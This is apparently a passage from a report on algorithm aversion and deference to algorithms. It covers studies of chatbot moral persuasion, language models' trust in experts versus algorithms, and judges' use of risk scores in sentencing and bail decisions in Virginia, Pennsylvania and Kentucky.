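The war and trolley dilemmas were serious but hypothetical. Responsibility for real consequences might make people more careful or, as Castelo and colleagues' results suggest, less trusting of algorithms. The strongest hint that moral distrust reduces a machine's influence comes from the bridge dilemma, where the participant would have to kill someone by hand, but the difference between the advisors narrowly missed statistical significance.

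People may also change their moral judgment of an act without changing their view of what should be done about it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments, and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot shifted their judgments by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the shifts were larger two weeks later, but their views on punishment did not shift. A model might likewise persuade the caseworker that a grieving claimant did nothing wrong by missing the deadline, without persuading her that the office should pay him.

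### Language models choosing between people and algorithms

A language model asked whether to follow a person or an algorithm may be biased towards one of them. Bo and colleagues tested eight language models in mid-2024. When asked for trust ratings from 1 to 100, all eight rated human experts higher than algorithms on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet on one. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each was the better one equally often, so an unbiased model would have bet on the algorithm half the time. When the predictions were about whether offenders would reoffend, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time, and most of them often chose it even when the expert had the better record.

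The pattern had largely changed when the team tested six newer models in January 2026. On average, these models rated experts and algorithms about equally, and they were much better at picking the more accurate source. They still tended to pick it more reliably when it was the algorithm, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). An office that relies on a language model for such comparisons would need to repeat the test whenever it changes models.

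## What judges do when a guideline, a risk score and their own view conflict

In some American courts, a written sentencing guideline, a statistical risk score and the judge's own view can each point to a different sentence. Of the settings researchers have studied, this is the closest to the caseworker's, because one official considers both a rule and a prediction and can depart from either. The risk scores come from risk assessment tools, which use facts such as a defendant's age and criminal record to estimate how likely the defendant is to offend again or miss a court date.

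### Virginia's guideline and its points score

Virginia added a risk tool to its sentencing guidelines statewide in 2002. The legislature had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes, and it wanted to free prison beds by keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe what happens after a conviction for a drug offence, larceny or fraud:

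1. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in worksheets on the offence and the defendant's record. These produce a range of sentences, which the guidelines recommend but do not require.
2. If the guidelines recommend jail or prison and the defendant has no violent convictions, another worksheet produces a risk score.
3. If the score is below a cutoff, a ticked box under the range reads "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Instead of prison, the alternative is probation or a shorter jail term. Instead of jail, it is probation or another sentence without incarceration.
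4. The judge chooses the sentence. Both the range and the recommended alternative count as complying with the guidelines, but any other sentence requires a written explanation.

Suppose a 45-year-old woman is convicted of fraud. The guideline range centres on 14 months in prison, but her risk score is low, so the risk tool recommends probation or a short stay in jail. The judge may think she deserves three years because she stole from an elderly employer. He can follow the guideline or the tool without comment, but he has to justify a three-year sentence in writing if it is outside the range.

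The tool is only a partial stand-in for a learned model. Its designers derived the points from data on 1,500 nonviolent offenders, much as a model is trained on past cases, but a judge can read the whole formula and add up the score by hand. A more complex model would barely have improved the predictions. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares the tool with a random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees. Given one randomly chosen person who reoffended and one who did not, the points score ranked the reoffender higher 57.9% of the time and the random forest did so 59.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Judges might still have reacted differently to a model they could not read.

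### How much the recommendation changed sentences

Defendants just below the cutoff received the tool's recommendation and those just above it did not. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so comparing them isolates the effect of the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In the appendix, the estimated difference in sentence length is 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of nearly 11 months, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a few days to more than three months.

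Judges therefore used the tool but often rejected its advice. The effect at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. *Assessing Risk* (2019), a summary of several studies of Virginia's judges, reports a separate analysis of sentences from 2016. The table shows how often defendants received an alternative punishment.

| Period | Tool recommended an alternative | Tool did not recommend one |
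|---|---|---|
| Early years of the tool (Stevenson and Doleac) | 44% | 16% |
| 2016 (*Assessing Risk*) | 42% | 23% |

When the guideline recommended incarceration and the tool recommended an alternative, judges followed the tool less than half the time. They also gave some defendants an alternative that neither had recommended. The difference between the columns overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have been more lenient towards many low-scoring defendants even without it.

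About 80% of all felony sentences complied with the guidelines over the same years. That rate can't be compared directly with the rate for the tool, because it covers many other crimes, a range is easier to satisfy than a single recommendation, and a judge who accepted the tool's alternative was also complying with the guidelines. Judges might also have chosen many of the same sentences without any guideline. Better evidence of a guideline's influence comes from a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which Albright (2024) describes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. They studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the guideline's recommendation, and found that recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentence.

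Virginia also gave its judges more reason to follow the guideline than the tool. Judges had to explain a sentence outside the guidelines, but not a decision to send a low-risk defendant to prison within the recommended range. From 2009, the legislature formally considered compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint a judge. Researchers asked Virginia's judges about a rule that would require written reasons for refusing an alternative sentence the tool recommended. About six in ten thought the rule would lead to more alternative sentences, but two thirds opposed it, several because of the extra paperwork.

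Prosecutors in effect made some of the overrides attributed to judges. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and in many of those cases the judge only had to approve a sentence that the prosecution and defence had agreed on.

### Why the tool did not reduce incarceration or reoffending

In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. The estimates in the appendix are compatible with only small improvements. After the tool arrived, the share of eligible defendants who were incarcerated rose by about 1 percentage point relative to cases the tool did not cover (95% confidence interval roughly −1 to 3). The share with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points (interval about −0.2 to 1.8).

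Judges became harsher towards defendants with high scores, so incarceration did not fall. The tool could only recommend leniency, and the guideline's range stayed in place for anyone above the cutoff. Yet according to the 2019 working paper, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges appear to have read an empty recommendation box as advice against leniency. Something similar could happen in the benefits office if the contractor's model flagged only late claims that deserved payment, since staff might treat the lack of a flag as a reason to refuse.

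Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended range, yet sentences for rape fell by roughly 24% after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score gave judges some protection. Several judges told them they felt safer being lenient when they could point to the score as a second opinion. This fits the evidence from mock jurors that an official who follows an approved system risks less blame than one who acts alone.

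### Leniency towards young defendants

The risk scores and the judges' views differed most clearly on age. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the nine points for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult. The points reflect young people's higher risk of reoffending, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people more impulsive and less blameworthy.

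Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative punishment than older defendants with the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence. These figures come from converting the statistical estimates in the appendix to percentages.

| Characteristic | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
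| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

These figures also take account of the random forest's predictions. If judges had been lenient towards young people because something in the records made them look safer than their scores implied, adding those predictions should have shrunk the difference. It fell only from 23.0% to 22.7%. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges were pursuing another aim rather than making prediction errors. Judges may still have noticed something in court that was missing from the records, such as a supportive family, but this would explain the leniency only if they noticed such things more often in young defendants than in older ones.

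Judges' aims in sentencing can justify some departures from the risk score but not others. Mercy for the young has a long legal tradition, and judges may also have hesitated to separate mothers from their children. No accepted aim of sentencing explains why Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score. Some of that difference may reflect case facts missing from the data, but an office should not assume that overrides are principled just because they follow a pattern.

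Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. The result depends on the alternative punishment. If every low-risk defendant had avoided incarceration, the share of eligible defendants going to jail or prison would have fallen by about 19 percentage points, from 76%. If the low-risk defendants facing prison had instead received 12 months in jail, the share would have fallen by about 7 points.

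The tool's arrival raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The working paper's simulation put the increase at 15 points if judges had fully complied. Whether the judges' departures were a failure or a safeguard therefore depends on how much one thinks youth should excuse, which no measure of predictive accuracy can settle.

### Differences between courts, and the lack of alternatives

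*Assessing Risk* reports that the share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative in 2016, 42% overall, ranged from 22% to 67% between judicial circuits and from 7% to 85% between individual judges. Two people with the same low score could therefore have very different chances of receiving an alternative, depending on the judge. Some judges saw few such cases, so chance accounts for part of the range.

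The researchers mailed a survey to all of Virginia's circuit judges, and 85 (53%) replied. A strong majority agreed that sentences for drug and property crimes should take account of the risk of reoffending, and said they usually considered the tool's results. Some were openly hostile, including one who paid little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." But only about 12% were uncomfortable with the tool's use or goals, or preferred to rely on their own judgment.

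More judges complained that they had nowhere to send people. Seventy percent rated local drug and mental health programmes as "less than adequate", and another 5% said they were virtually non-existent. The sentencing data were consistent with this complaint, as judges' likelihood of choosing an alternative without jail rose from 44% in the areas with the fewest treatment resources to 71% in those with the most. These percentages presumably describe only offenders who received some kind of alternative, since fewer than half of low-risk offenders received any. The correlation does not prove that more programmes would change sentences, because areas with good services may differ in other ways, such as having more lenient voters. But it suggests that some judges rejected the recommendation because they could not carry it out properly, whatever they thought of the prediction.

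Judges' distrust of a weak tool does not explain the pattern well either. The state revised the tool after a 2012 study, in which 12% of low-risk drug offenders had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 44% of higher-risk ones. Among property offenders, the figures were 19% and 38%. Yet judges in 2016 followed the recommendation about as often as they had at the beginning. They may not have known how accurate the revised tool was, because the worksheets showed a score and a tick without a probability of reoffending.

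### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Judges in Pennsylvania used their state's sentencing tool even less. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 criminal judges and other officials in the state's criminal legal system and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Pruss attributes this to how courts and the sentencing system are organised, not to judges' personal distrust of algorithms. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pruss adds that judges vary widely in their use of such tools and follow them inconsistently for different types of defendants, contrary to the common assumption that officials rely on them uncritically.

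The advice from Pennsylvania's tool was also unusually easy to ignore. According to The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania’s Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, the tool predicts reconviction from a defendant's gender, age and criminal record, and advises judges to gather more information about lower-risk defendants before sentencing them. Virginia's tool instead recommends an alternative to incarceration. A busy judge could think the Pennsylvania tool's prediction was sound and still see no reason to use it.

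Interviews with 23 people cannot show how common each reason is, and judges who distrust a tool may prefer to blame procedures. But the study shows why records of use can mislead. If the benefits office found that its staff never opened the model's recommendations, it would need to check whether the recommendations were timely and useful before concluding that staff disliked machines.

### Kentucky's presumption of release

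In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate risk score. After an arrest, a court officer calculates the score, from 0 to 24, using questions about such things as missed court dates and pending cases. The officer tells a judge by telephone whether the risk is low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

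The formula for the score stayed the same, so the change shows the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction judges already had. Albright compared defendants covered by the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who were not. Before the law, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points, so judges still required money bail for roughly half of the defendants covered by the recommendation.

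Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them, in which case the increase would partly reflect the prediction rather than the recommendation. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased releases without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cutoff. Releases also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low-risk without a score.

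Albright explains the effect with a simple model of a judge's incentives. Let m be the chance of misconduct if the judge releases a defendant without money bail, and B the cost to the judge of being blamed for it. Let d be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D the cost of detention. The judge will release the defendant without money bail if

m × B < d × D

Suppose m is 0.15, B is 5, d is 0.5 and D is 1. The left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge requires money. Now suppose a recommendation from the legislature lets the judge share the blame, and B falls to 3. The judge's prediction is the same, but the left side is now 0.45, so the judge releases the defendant.

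*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. This is further evidence that blame matters, since such a brief change presumably didn't come from greater trust in the algorithm.

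The Kentucky law's effect may not have lasted. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after assessments became mandatory. But Stevenson (2018) found that judges gradually returned to their old habits, and that by 2015 overall release rates were lower than before the law.

#### Unequal departures by race

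Judges departed from the recommendation unevenly by race. Before the law, about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants were released without money bail. In the 2024 version, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised these rates by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The difference appeared even between defendants with identical scores.

Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so there would have been a gap of 3.3 points even if every judge had followed the recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so in this case the judges' discretion made the outcome less equal.

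Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges responding differently to Black defendants. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful the share was above 30%. For every 10-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller. When Albright's analysis accounted for differences in how each judge responded, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had found a similar pattern.

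Albright suggests that the recommendation may give judges less political protection in racially mixed areas, but other differences between counties could also explain the pattern. An office that checks its staff for bias one at a time could miss this kind of inequality. Even if each caseworker treated all her claimants alike, the office could still treat groups unequally if the branches that serve them responded differently to the model.

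### Aversion, different aims or better information

Court records cannot show algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because they do not reveal how judges would have treated the same recommendation from a person. They do show that judges do not always disregard algorithms. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky changed their decisions when a recommendation appeared. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared defendants booked just before and just after a large Texas county introduced risk scores. The scores also changed decisions there, leading to more releases without financial conditions and less detention before trial, mainly among poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, though there were signs of a small rise in nonviolent offences.

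Different aims explain Virginia judges' leniency towards young offenders better than distrust of the risk score does. Different aims explain less about bail, where judges have the narrower legal task of setting the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public. Punishment is not supposed to matter before a conviction, so researchers can more reasonably compare judges' overrides with a prediction of misconduct.

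Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges with an algorithm whose bail recommendations they could override. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Managers who overruled a hiring test also did worse on average. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to dramatic recent events.

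Meehl's broken-leg test allows judges to use extra information well, but those who do are hard to tell apart from colleagues who only believe they do. A court could compare each judge's overrides with later outcomes and give more freedom to the judges whose overrides helped. That would work for missed court dates, but not for a sentence that a judge shortened out of mercy, because a new offence would not prove that mercy was wrong.

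The benefits office's caseworker may also have less freedom than these judges. Albright cites Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency stopped its risk tool from recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall. But its officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone, perhaps because they lacked a judge's independence. A caseworker whose manager can reverse her decisions and assess her performance is in some ways more like those officers than like a judge.
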